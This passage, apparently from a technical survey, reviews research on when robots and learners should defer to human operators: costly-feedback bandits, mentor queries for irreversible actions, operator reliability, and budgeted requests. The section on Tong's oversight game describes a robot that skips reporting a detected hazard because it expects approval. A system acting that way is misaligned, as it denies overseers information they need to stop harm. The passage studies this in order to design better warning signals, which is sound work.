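*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2022) studies a general version of the problem in which a system learns only when it asks an expert. In its main example, a junior doctor diagnoses one patient after another. For each patient, software accepts the diagnosis, replaces it with its own or requests a senior doctor's. A request carries a larger penalty than a replacement, but only a request reveals the right diagnosis. Without the junior doctor, the problem is whether a machine should act on its own or ask an expert.

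A rule that minimises only the immediate expected cost explores a little, because it requests help whenever the software is unsure. It fails when the software is confident and wrong. Suppose a request costs 0.3, an error costs 1, a replacement is free, and the software assigns a 75% probability to a diagnosis that is wrong. Using that diagnosis appears to cost 0.25, so the software doesn't request help, and it may make the same mistake with the next similar patient.

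The usual bandit exploration methods don't fix this. With three possible diagnoses there are five arms (accept, request, and one replacement for each diagnosis), and only request produces feedback, so choosing an arm at random yields no feedback four times in five. Optimism does more harm, because it makes the uninformative arms look better and so reduces requests. Jarrett and colleagues also prove that the problem is harder than a standard contextual bandit.

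Their own method, UMPIRE, reduces the price of a request when the answer is likely to be informative. It keeps many versions of its model that fit the data so far and calculates

information = (uncertainty of their average prediction) − (average uncertainty of their separate predictions).

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses. If every version gives each diagnosis 50%, the information is zero and the request keeps its full penalty. An answer would settle this patient's case but would not improve the software's predictions for later ones. If half the versions give one diagnosis 100% and the other half give the other diagnosis 100%, the average is still 50%, but an answer would rule out half the versions. With the default setting, the software applies no penalty to that request.

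Jarrett and colleagues tested this on six data sets, with random errors in the simulated junior's decisions, and UMPIRE had the lowest regret on all six. In 2,000 rounds with data from an Alzheimer's study, UMPIRE accepted an average of 90 wrong diagnoses, compared with 305 for the immediate-cost rule and 220 for a rule that added random requests in 10% of rounds. A rule tuned afterwards to make requests at the same rate as UMPIRE, but without regard to the patient, accepted 128, so UMPIRE gained both from asking often enough and from choosing the right cases. Its advantage shrank when the expert was less consistent or requests carried a smaller penalty.

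### Paying to see a result

In other jobs, someone can check the robot's work at a cost. A shelf-stacking robot may not be able to tell whether it put a box in the right place, but a worker can walk over and look. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) adds this choice to a bandit. In every episode, the algorithm picks an arm and decides whether to observe the reward at a cost c.

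Regret grows faster when feedback has a cost. Tucker and colleagues prove that if each observation costs c, worst-case regret over T episodes, including observation costs, must grow at least in proportion to c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). An ordinary bandit can keep regret to roughly √T. With eight times as many episodes, the bound for costly feedback quadruples, while √T grows by a factor of about 2.8.

Their simplest method pays for the first n results and then stops. If the underlying bandit's regret over n observed episodes is at most K√n, and its average performance doesn't get worse afterwards, the total is at most

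cn + TK/√n.

The first term is the loss from collecting observations, and the second is the loss from having learned too little. Their sum is smallest at n = (TK/2c)^(2/3). With K = 1 and c = 0.5, a robot that will work for 1,000 episodes should collect 100 results. One that will work for 8,000 should collect 400, a smaller share of its episodes, because what it learns stays useful for longer.

Another of their algorithms stops requesting observations when the arms are too similar for the difference to matter. For two arms, 1,000 episodes, a penalty of 0.2 per observation and 95% confidence, the cut-off is a difference in reward of about 0.26. Below that, using the worse arm for the whole deployment loses less than the total penalty for the observations that their bound allows for finding the better one. The bound is cautious, so a real robot would probably still benefit from finding the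 better arm when the difference is smaller.

Without a context to observe, an algorithm of this kind never resumes checks once it stops them, because it gets no new data. This is deliberate, and it is efficient if nothing changes. But if someone rearranges the shelves, the robot won't detect that its work has got worse, so a designer should keep a few checks throughout the deployment.

### Can a reward include what an answer teaches?

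DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that bandits are a poor fit for learning to defer. Their system learns to send each case to one of several experts, and during training it pays for each check of whether an expert would have been right. If the reward is the expert's accuracy, a bandit learns to pick the most accurate expert for each case. But the system may learn more from a less accurate expert's answer if the candidate rules it is still considering disagree about that expert. Adding a "do not query" arm doesn't solve the problem, because its reward would have to account for the unknown value of the information the system misses.

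Their method instead is more likely to query an expert the more the remaining rules disagree. On ten data sets, it matched the accuracy of a method that consults every expert on every case, using less than 40% of the queries. Part of this reduction comes from consulting at most one expert per case, which by itself limits the method to 50% of the queries with two experts and about 4% with 26.

DeSalvo and colleagues also judge the system by how well its final rule works on new cases, whereas bandit algorithms are judged by every loss during learning. The second measure is better for a robot that learns on the job, because somebody has to free it from the doorway each time it fails.

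DeSalvo and colleagues' main objection is correct about the reward, but a bandit doesn't have to choose by expected reward alone. LinUCB's bonus and UMPIRE's discount depend on the learner's uncertainty and influence the choice without being part of the reward. They supply some of the value that DeSalvo and colleagues find missing.

LinUCB's bonus measures only uncertainty about an arm's own reward, so it doesn't account for how a demonstration could improve the robot's skill. Suppose the door robot passes narrow doors 82% of the time. With a failure cost of 5, acting alone costs 0.90 on average and deferring costs 1, so the robot acts alone under the break-even rule. If one demonstration would raise its success rate to 90%, each later solo attempt would cost only 0.50 on average. Deferring once would cost an extra 0.10 and save 0.40 at every narrow door after that. LinUCB leaves this saving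 out of the operator arm's score, however large the bonus on the robot's own arm is.

The value of an answer also depends on how often the robot will use it. Tucker and colleagues' formula includes the length of the deployment, but LinUCB with a constant α and UMPIRE's discount don't. Both may therefore lead a robot that is about to leave service to explore to gain information it will hardly use.

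### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All these methods assume that the robot can recover from a failed experiment. Plaut and colleagues drop this assumption in a 2024 paper where the learner can ask a mentor what to do. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run minus the learner's chance. They want regret to approach zero as runs get longer, without the learner constantly asking for help.

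Their proof that this is impossible in general divides the range of situations into many short stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one stretch reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 4,000, and the learner asks 100 questions in 10,000 rounds. It then has to guess in at least 900 stretches, and it picks the wrong action in about 4,500 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 32%, while the mentor's is 100%.

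Small risks add up over a longer run. With a million rounds, 10,000 stretches and 1,000 questions, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000, even though each mistake is a tenth as risky.

The learner can do better if the mentor follows a simple pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known family with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations that rules in the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "drive if the opening is wider than a fixed width" has a VC dimension of 1. A mentor following such a rule never approves a narrow door and rejects a wider one, so the learner can infer something about other doors from each answer. The theorem also requires either that situations vary somewhat randomly or that the family meets a stricter standard of simplicity. Plaut and colleagues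 leave open whether a finite VC dimension would be enough if an adversary picked every situation.

Similarity between situations limits the harm from the remaining mistakes. Plaut and colleagues assume that, in situation x,

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Here x′ is any other situation, and L measures how quickly a borrowed action can become dangerous as the two situations get further apart. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate rules and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. Before it acts on a rule, it looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

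The robot should compare its situation with past ones in which the mentor chose the same action. Suppose it is about to drive forward near a staircase. The mentor once told it to stop at a spot five centimetres away, and the nearest spot where the mentor told it to drive forward is a metre away. The situation looks familiar, but the robot has no nearby evidence that driving forward is safe, so it should ask.

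In the 2024 model, avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to a learner that must also do its job well, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets it. In the paper's example, the learner chooses between two unknown actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. Without help, the learner can't tell which is which. Under some earlier theories, a learner is judged only by how well it does from its current position, so a learner in Hell counts as successful. The 2025 paper instead compares the learner's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

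Under comparable assumptions about the mentor and about similarity, they prove that average regret per step and the rate of questions both approach zero. The key step is to show that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the general model must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than the 2024 one, because average regret can approach zero even if total regret keeps growing, but it covers ordinary performance as well as safety.

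The rate of questions may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the rate after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is 0.10 for two numbers, 0.25 for four and 0.82 for 33. The researchers say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations. A camera image of a closed glass door may be almost identical to one of an open doorway, and a robot that compared pixels would reuse the wrong action.

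### Deciding where the robot may experiment

An experiment is worthwhile only if the robot will meet similar situations again. Suppose it can pass a new type of door either 95% or 30% of the time, and both are equally likely. With the door robot's costs, a solo attempt costs 1.875 on average, which is 0.875 more than deferring. If the door is easy, each later solo attempt saves 0.75 on average. Even if one attempt showed whether the door was easy, the robot would have to meet this type of door at least three more times for the expected savings to exceed the extra cost of the experiment. A designer can let the robot experiment first in common situations where failures are easy to fix, and leave rare situations to the operator.

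Designers can also set a minimum expected performance for experiments. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes an algorithm that uses its best estimate only when the lower end of the plausible range for the reward is above a safety threshold. Suppose a door robot may act alone only if its lower bound is at least 0.5 and its upper bound is above the break-even probability of 0.8. If its estimate is 0.7 ± 0.15, the bounds are 0.55 and 0.85, so it can try. If its estimate is 0.6 ± 0.25, the upper bound is still 0.85 but the lower bound is 0.35, so it has to defer.

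Such a minimum is meant to make the robot always defer in some situations. Deferring doesn't raise the lower bound, so the evidence has to come from other attempts. Successes at slightly wider doors, for example, can gradually allow the robot to try narrower ones. The minimum applies to average performance, though, so a robot that meets it may still fail often.

Data from simulations or earlier attempts can help the robot avoid some of its worst early decisions. Jarrett and colleagues suggest using such data with their method, and the 2025 paper on irreversible mistakes notes that existing data could greatly reduce the need to ask. But *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that no fixed number of initial samples makes a greedy rule completely safe from the trap. If a robot passes a door 90% of the time and its designer records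 ten attempts in advance, the recorded average has a 26% chance of being 0.8 or lower, which would make the robot defer from the start. The chance is 13% with 20 attempts and about 2% with 50.

Simulated attempts should also count for less than real ones. Suppose the door robot passes a simulated door 45 times out of 50, but the real door is much harder. If a simulated attempt counts as much as a real one, the robot's rule with α = 1 and no forgetting means it could fail 11 times in a row before deferring. If each simulated attempt counts as a tenth of a real one, it would defer after three failures. Logged episodes that the operator handled don't show how the robot would have done, but a later section explains what they can still be used for.

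The best time to retry depends on why the robot might succeed now. If its skill is fixed and the first failure may have been bad luck, a bonus that grows with the logarithm of time makes retries increasingly rare. If the robot is still learning, a sliding window like that of Rigter and colleagues is more suitable because it keeps allowing new attempts. A software update or a set of new demonstrations is also a good reason to retry, whatever the schedule. A failed retry carries a smaller penalty when somebody is already standing nearby. If that halves the penalty from 5 to 2.5, the break-even probability of success drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

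Where a failure would be irreparable, limiting exploration to 1% of episodes isn't enough protection. A robot that reaches the top of a staircase 1,000 times would experiment there about ten times, and if each attempt carried a 5% risk of a fall, the chance of at least one fall would be about 40%. The robot should therefore have no "act alone" arm in such places. The same applies where its sensors can't tell a dangerous place from a safe one, since it can't avoid experimenting in places it doesn't recognise as dangerous.

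## Operators who differ, make mistakes or do not act on a request

Leaving dangerous decisions to the operator makes a robot safer only if the operator responds and gets them right. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, without causing a crash. Waymo's cars already handled this situation badly. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) adds that Waymo had issued a recall the previous December, after Texas officials said its cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year.

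A robot can treat an answer as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose it is 90% sure that the signals are on, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the worker says "No", the probability that the signals are on is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

At those odds the car should stay where it is and ask again. The calculation assumes that the worker's errors are unrelated to the robot's, which is doubtful if both rely on the same camera image.

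### Choosing whom to ask

McGuire, Furlong and colleagues (2018), in *Failure is Not an Option*, designed an early bandit for robots with several possible helpers. They simulated a Mars mission with astronauts on the planet and ground controllers on Earth. The robot has already failed at part of its task, so each arm is a person and there is no "act alone" arm. Space agencies usually assign one operator to a robot in advance, but astronauts have other work, sleep, tire and improve with practice.

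The bandit predicts the reward from asking a particular helper as

expected reward = zᵀβ + xᵀθ.

Here z describes the surroundings (the season and the light), and its coefficients β are the same for all helpers. The vector x describes the helper by hours awake, hours in the current location, hours since eating, and stress, and its coefficients θ are separate for each helper. This is the hybrid version of LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced along with the ordinary one. McGuire and colleagues ran a separate bandit for each kind of subtask (navigating, manipulating objects and handling samples).

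At any moment z is the same for every helper, so the shared term can't change which helper has the highest estimate, but it does help with learning. If all helpers do worse in the dark, the model can attribute this to the light rather than to whoever happened to help at night.

The reward is the benefit of the help divided by its cost. The basic cost is between 1 and 10, depending on the subtask. Asking someone in a spacesuit adds 10, and waking someone adds 100. With a benefit of 10 and a basic cost of 5, the reward is 2 for a helper indoors, 0.67 for one in a spacesuit and 0.095 for one who was asleep. If the reward were benefit minus cost, the same three requests would score 5, −5 and −95. Division seems too lenient about waking people, since waking a helper scores slightly better than asking someone awake who turns out to be no help (a reward of 0). Division also favours low-cost help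 that achieves little, since a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1 beats a benefit of 10 at a cost of 6.

McGuire and colleagues ran each scenario 500 times, with a request every five simulated minutes. The strongest baseline was a fixed table that assigned one helper to each kind of subtask. They built it in hindsight by counting which helper would most often have been the best choice, so a real mission could not have such a table. The contextual bandit overtook this baseline after 465 selections with 4 helpers and after 670 with 20. The contextual bandit also had significantly lower regret than random choice, a table based on prior expectations of each helper's skill, and a bandit that ignored context, which barely beat random choice.

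At one request every five minutes, 465 selections take about 39 hours. A robot that needed help ten times a day would take six to seven weeks, or more than nine weeks with 20 helpers. McGuire and colleagues suggest first training the bandit on data from practice missions on Earth or from simulations.

Some of the bandit's mistakes while learning affected the crew. In one run, at the 100th selection, it woke a sleeping crew member to handle a sample, and its regret jumped. About 1,400 selections later, it gave the same kind of task to the same person, who was now awake and was the best choice. McGuire and colleagues conclude that the bandit had adapted, though one good choice in one run is weak evidence. The four numbers that describe a helper don't include location, so the bandit could recognise a sleeping person only indirectly, for example from zero hours awake. A designer can take sleeping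 people off the list of helpers, except in emergencies, so that the robot doesn't have to learn by experiment that people dislike being woken.

The simulation also suits the bandit because the benefit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context, multiplied by a factor for practice, which is close to what a linear model assumes. All the weights lie between 0 and 1, so the published formula makes helpers more useful the longer they have been awake and the hungrier and more stressed they are. The results show that the bandit can learn a roughly linear pattern, but they give little evidence of whether it could learn how fatigue affects real astronauts.

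The practice factor breaks the assumption that choices don't affect later rewards. It starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 each time a helper does that kind of subtask, so a helper is worth twice as much after ten requests. Trying many helpers early delays this improvement. The reported regret does not include this delay, because McGuire and colleagues compare each policy with the best choice under the conditions that policy's past choices created.

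A simpler method would pick the best helper who is awake and indoors. McGuire and colleagues concede that adding such rules to a fixed table might work reasonably well in simulation, but they argue that on a real mission nobody knows enough about what makes help useful to write the rules in advance. They didn't test this method, so it isn't clear how much of the bandit's advantage comes from avoiding helpers who are asleep or in spacesuits.

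The team then tested the idea with people. *Multi-Arm Bandits for Automated Decision Making* (McGuire, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), a set of workshop slides, reports trials of about 150 selections in which regret improved once the bandit had learned how the context mattered. The team was still working on how to initialise the bandit and how to model people who change. *Everybody Needs Somebody Sometimes* (McGuire, Furlong and colleagues, 2019) describes a validation that used physiological measurements and helpers' past performance to choose whom to ask.

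### How often people agree to help

The simulated astronauts never refuse a request, but people with no duty to a robot often do. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people did maintenance jobs in a virtual office, where a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Of the 1,260 requests, people led the robot to the right room in 29.3%, ignored it in 45.3% and clicked "Can't Help" in 21.3%. In the remaining 4.1%, they accepted but led it wrongly or stopped at once. When people accepted, they succeeded about 88% of the time, so the main problem was getting them to accept.

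Nanavati and colleagues fitted a logistic model to these responses:

chance of help = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ.

Here h is the person's own helpfulness, which the robot can't observe directly. It averages 0 across people and has a variance of 5.89. The variable b is how busy the person is, from 0 for free time to 1 for no time to spare, and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. The table gives the model's predictions for an average person and for people one standard deviation below and above average. "Rarely" means the robot asked in one of the last five encounters, and "always" means it asked in all five.

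| Person's helpfulness | Free time | Just enough time to help, robot rarely asks | Just enough time to help, robot always asks | Just enough time for own job, robot rarely asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 8% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 49% | 24% | 11% | 7% |
| Above average | 92% | 78% | 58% | 46% |

Frequent requests made no significant difference in free time, but they put people off when they were busy.

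The robot learns more about a person from a refusal when that person has time to spare. Suppose it meets someone who is equally likely to belong to the top or the bottom row of the table. If the person refuses in free time, the probability that they are the helpful type falls from 50% to 8%. If they refuse while they barely have time for their own job, it falls only to about 35%. A robot that records refusals but not how busy people were will mistake helpful people for unhelpful ones if it happened to meet them when they were busy.

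In a second study, with 100 people, Nanavati and colleagues compared robots that used different versions of the model. Each robot scored 1 point for each correct room and lost 0.2 points for each request.

| The model includes | Score | Requests | Requests that brought help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual helpfulness and context | 2.74 | 7.8 | 49% |
| Context only | 1.87 | 9.6 | 34% |
| Individual helpfulness only | 1.80 | 10.4 | 33% |

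The robot using the full model asked less often and still got slightly more help. However, a robot that relies on helpful people gives them more work. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women in particular, since research has found that people expect women to be more helpful. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly.

Paid operators would probably respond far more often than these online participants, one of whom suggested that the robot ask the employees responsible for it. The effects may not be the same size in a control room, but how busy operators are and how often the robot asks could still matter.

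### How good the help is

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined what people do after they take over. Eight participants familiar with remote control watched a simulated robot arm learn three tasks and intervened when they judged it was failing or making too little progress. The researchers also trained a reference controller for each task, which let them estimate how good any movement was.

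By this measure, the person's movement was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30% of interventions left the robot further from its goal than before. After a person's corrective movement, the shortest way to finish the task took on average 3.16 times as many steps as after the best possible movement, compared with 1.91 times for movements from ordinary demonstrations. An operator's record in demonstrations may therefore overstate how well they will handle a robot in trouble.

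We can't use these percentages directly in the break-even rule, which requires the chance that a whole episode succeeds. An operator can make several poor movements and still finish the job. The reference controller may also score a sound alternative too low, such as gripping an object from the other side. The participants also chose when to step in, whereas in deferral the robot makes that choice.

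People tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled. A rule based on recent progress identified 61% of interventions in held-out data, but only about 18% of the moments it flagged were interventions. Supervisors' interventions are therefore hard to predict, and a supervisor who waits for a stall may not stop a robot that is moving quickly towards a mistake.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat corrections as hints about what to try rather than as right answers. Their learning method gives the robot a bonus for corrected movements but keeps that bonus out of its estimates of how well the task is going. On real robots, this raised success by 10% to 50% with almost 30% less human effort than other methods. As a similar safeguard, the door robot stops imitating demonstrations that it estimates are clearly worse than what it would do itself.

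### Learning the operator's success rate

A robot can estimate the operator's chance of success as it does its own, from context and past results. This also requires some exploration, because the robot sees the operator's results only when it defers.

Suppose a robot passes a type of door 60% of the time and the operator passes it 90% of the time. With an intervention cost of 1 and a failure cost of 5, the average cost is 1.5 for deferring and 2 for acting alone. The robot's starting estimate for the operator is the correct 0.9, but it is weighted as only two earlier results (1.8 successes and 0.2 failures). If the operator fails the first time, the estimate falls to 1.8/3 = 0.6 and the break-even probability falls to 0.4, below the robot's 60% success rate. A greedy robot then always acts alone, because its own attempts provide no data about the operator, and its average cost is 0.5 higher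 per episode than if it deferred. This would happen to one such robot in ten.

Either of two changes prevents this. The designer can give the starting estimate the weight of ten results, so that one failure lowers it only to 0.82 and the robot keeps deferring. Alternatively, the designer can add the uncertainty, which is 0.245 after the failure, to the operator's estimate as a bonus. The total of 0.845 raises the break-even probability to 0.645, so the robot asks again. If the robot's own estimate also has a bonus, one bonus favours acting alone and the other favours deferring, and in close cases the robot chooses the option it knows less about.

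It helps to estimate separately whether operators respond and whether they succeed once they do. Let r be the chance of a response and p_c the chance of success after one. If the robot acts alone when nobody responds, asking is worthwhile when

r × (p_c − p_r) × c_f > c_d,

or, after rearranging, when p_r < p_c − c_d/(r × c_f). With the same costs and p_c = 0.9, the robot should ask when its own chance of success is below 0.7 if operators always respond, below 0.5 if they respond half the time and below 0.23 if they respond 30% of the time. This assumes that an ignored request costs as much as an answered one. If ignored requests cost nothing, r cancels out and the threshold stays at 0.7. A designer should therefore measure what an unanswered request costs, including the time the robot spends waiting.

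Raw success rates can mislead because the robot and the operator face different cases. Suppose the robot handles easy doors itself, with a 95% success rate, and defers at hard doors, where the operator succeeds 80% of the time and the robot would succeed 40% of the time. The robot's recorded success rate is higher than the operator's, but the robot should still defer at hard doors. Estimates of the operator's success should therefore use the same information about the door as estimates of the robot's.

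A new operator has no record, so Nanavati and colleagues start each new person at the population average and adjust from there. They keep the adjustment slow because their model mispredicted 22% of responses and a surprising refusal may have nothing to do with the person's character.

### Helpers who come and go

Operators work in shifts, and their accuracy may drop as they tire. Dang and colleagues developed a learner for classification tasks that allows for both. For each case, it is given the experts who are available, then either classifies the case itself or passes it to one of them. They tested the learner on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, each of whom knew two of the four topics and guessed at the others. Even as the experts' availability and knowledge changed, the experts it chose were usually right.

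Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret over T cases grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) if the loss used in training tracks the real loss closely enough. Halving the bound on average regret then takes eight times as many cases. The bound also grows with the number of labels and experts. In the abstract of the published version, they give this growth as proportional, but in the revised paper they give it as a power of 3/2, so doubling the number of labels and experts multiplies the bound by about 2.8.

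Regret grows only with √T under an extra condition, but that condition is of little use for deferral. Each label gets a score equal to its probability, and each available expert gets a score of 1 minus the expert's expected cost. The condition requires one option to have nearly all of the total score, which means 99% for 10,000 cases. The label scores add up to 1 and no expert can score more than 1, so an expert can never have more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only when one label is almost certain and every available expert scores close to 0, and then there is no reason to defer. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical low-noise case and don't claim that their experiments satisfy it.

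The feedback in this model suits a robot, which also sees only the result of the option it chose. The exploration suits a robot less well. The learner behind the T^(2/3) bound picks at random in half of the first eight cases and then with a probability that shrinks as 1/t^(1/3), where t is the number of the current case. In a trial of 400 episodes, like the one with the real door, it would make about 79 random choices. Under the theory, the sequence of cases and the experts' availability and reliability may change in any way that doesn't depend on what the learner does. A robot breaks this condition if its requests tire the operators or make them less willing to help.

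### Correcting predictable errors

An operator who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose an operator judges the width of gaps from a camera image and overestimates by 4 cm on average, with a variance of 1, so the mean squared error is 4² + 1 = 17. If the robot's own estimates have a mean squared error of 9, the operator seems to be no help. Once the robot learns to subtract 4 cm from the operator's answers, their mean squared error falls to 1. With a penalty of 2 per question, the total loss from asking is 19 before the correction and 3 after it, compared with 9 for not asking.

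The robot can learn the correction only from answers it requests. If it judges the operator by the early results, it will stop asking before it has learned to correct the operator's answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm called Response-Aware UCB. The algorithm bounds how much of the early error could come from an unfinished correction, and favours experts whose answers might be valuable once the correction is complete. The correction is a curve that depends on how far the expert's answer is from the learner's own. The algorithm combines a curve fitted to each expert with one fitted to all of them, which gives it a starting point for new experts.

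Montreuil and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than √T × log(T + 1), measured against a rule that already knows whom to ask and the best correction of the permitted kind. On four streams of data, including temperature records from Melbourne, the algorithm's total cost was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven bandits that used answers unchanged. But when they gave a simpler UCB method the same ability to correct answers, it did equally well on three of the four streams. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting answers, and less from choosing more carefully when to ask. The experts in the weather tests were prediction models and simulated sensors, so the study doesn't show how consistent human errors are.

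The two theories make different demands on a robot.

| | Dang and colleagues | Montreuil and colleagues | What a robot may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Whether the chosen answer was right, and its cost | The true outcome in every round, plus any answer the learner paid for | After the operator drives, nobody knows how the robot would have done |
| Effect of asking | None on later cases or experts | None on the outcome that the learner predicts | Requests can tire or train operators, and an operator who drives changes what happens |
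| Model | Linear scores for each option | Fixed linear models for the best correction and for the expected losses | Skills and habits change with practice |
| Bound on regret | T^(2/3) | √T × log(T + 1) | |

A robot could meet the second set of conditions if the operator supplies a measurement that the robot can check later. In the gap example, the robot could measure the true width as it drives through, whether or not it had asked the operator. This wouldn't work if the robot avoided gaps it judged too narrow, because it would never measure them.

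### When the operator hears the request and trusts the plan

An operator can also respond promptly and competently but still let a dangerous plan go ahead. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses this with the example of a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. The robot's sensors can detect whether the shelf bracket is failing, but the operator on the floor can't see this. The table shows the probability of each outcome and its value to the operator.

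| Outcome | Value | Chance if the shelf is sound | Chance if the bracket is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The item drops | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30% faster | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

The plan is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is failing. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a failing bracket, so the expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Stopping the robot gives 0, so the operator prefers to let it go ahead. The operator would prefer to stop it only if they thought the chance of a failing bracket was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

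Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is failing. It can ask the operator to review the plan, which reduces the payoff by 100. If the operator regards requests as routine, this one doesn't change the 30% estimate and the operator approves the plan. The robot can predict this, so it goes ahead without asking, with an expected payoff of −840. It does so even though both want the same result and the robot has the information that would have prevented the accident.

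The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%, and the operator stops the robot.

| What a request means to the operator | Shelf sound (70%) | Bracket failing (30%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Robot goes ahead: +430 | Robot goes ahead without asking: −840 | +49 |
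| "I have found a hazard" | Robot goes ahead: +430 | Robot asks and the operator stops it: −100 | +271 |

Tong also assumes that the robot doesn't know the operator's priorities. There is a 50% chance that the operator would never want to stop the plan, even with a failing bracket, and then the request is wasted. The average gain from treating requests as warnings falls to 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. When the robot finds a hazard, asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would want to stop the plan is above about 12% (100/840). This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are. Rarer hazards make the arrangement less valuable overall, but the robot should still report each one.

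If the same situation recurs, the operator may also learn from accidents. In the warehouse, a single toppled stack or dropped item proves there is a hazard, because neither happens with a sound shelf. Where the outcomes are less clear, the operator may need to see many bad results before becoming suspicious. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though it expects the operator to approve the plan this time. The first request then brings an expected payoff of −940 instead of −840. In Tong's model, the operator afterwards recognises the request as a warning, and an operator who minds toppled stacks stops the plan from the next round on, which gives a payoff of −100 per round instead of −840. Tong shows that asking in this way is better than never asking if the robot gives enough weight to future rounds, but does not show that it is the best policy.

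Tong's robot always identifies hazards correctly and asks only when it has found one. Real robots also ask for other reasons, which makes a request weaker evidence of a hazard. Suppose 5% of shelves are hazardous and the robot reports all of them, but also asks about some sound shelves. An operator who reasons correctly will stop the robot after a request only if the probability of a hazard is at least about 34%, which means the robot must ask about fewer than roughly 10% of the sound shelves. If it asks about more, the operator is right to trust the plan despite the request. A bandit that asks whenever it is uncertain, as the feeding robot does, could easily exceed this limit. Designers can avoid the problem by using a separate signal for hazards and stating what the robot has found, such as a failing bracket, so that routine questions don't make the warnings less credible.

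## Sharing a few operators among many robots

The break-even rule uses the same intervention cost for every request, which is reasonable if an operator is always free. When several robots share an operator, or the operator can take only a certain number of calls, each request also uses up help that another episode may need more. The intervention cost should then include the value of that lost help, which changes from hour to hour. The feeding robot's workload model also varied the cost, but only to reflect the burden on one user.

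### A limited number of requests

Suppose a robot will face 100 doors and may ask an operator for help 20 times. Its chances of opening the doors alone are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the operator never fails. With an intervention cost of 1 and a failure cost of 5, the robot asks whenever its chance is below 80%, so it runs out of requests after about 25 doors. Its average chance at the doors where it asks is 40%, so the 20 requests prevent about 12 failures. Saving the requests for the 20 hardest doors would prevent about 18.

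With a 21st request, the robot could get help at a door that it has about a 20% chance of passing. That would save 4 in failure costs on average, or 3 after subtracting the intervention cost of 1. The *shadow price* of a scarce resource is the value of one more unit of it. Adding the shadow price of 3 to the intervention cost gives a total of 4, which lowers the break-even probability to 1 − 4/5 = 20%.

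The robot can recalculate its threshold as it goes. For this even spread of doors, the threshold is the number of requests left divided by the number of episodes left, capped at the usual 80%.

| Episodes left | Requests left | Shadow price | Asks if its chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 3.0 | 20% |
| 70 | 18 | 2.7 | 26% |
| 70 | 10 | 3.3 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 3.75 | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.5 | 50% |
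| 20 | 18 | 0 | 80% |

The penalty on each request rises only if the robot uses its requests faster than planned. If the robot has many requests left near the end, the penalty falls, because unused requests will be worth nothing.

This calculation requires knowing how hard the remaining doors will be. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, adapted a bandit algorithm that learns without this knowledge. It has two arms, a machine-learning model and a human expert, and a total budget B for T decisions. For each decision it compares

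model: optimistic estimate of the model's reward

expert: optimistic estimate of the expert's reward − (T/B) × γ × optimistic (low) estimate of the expert's cost.

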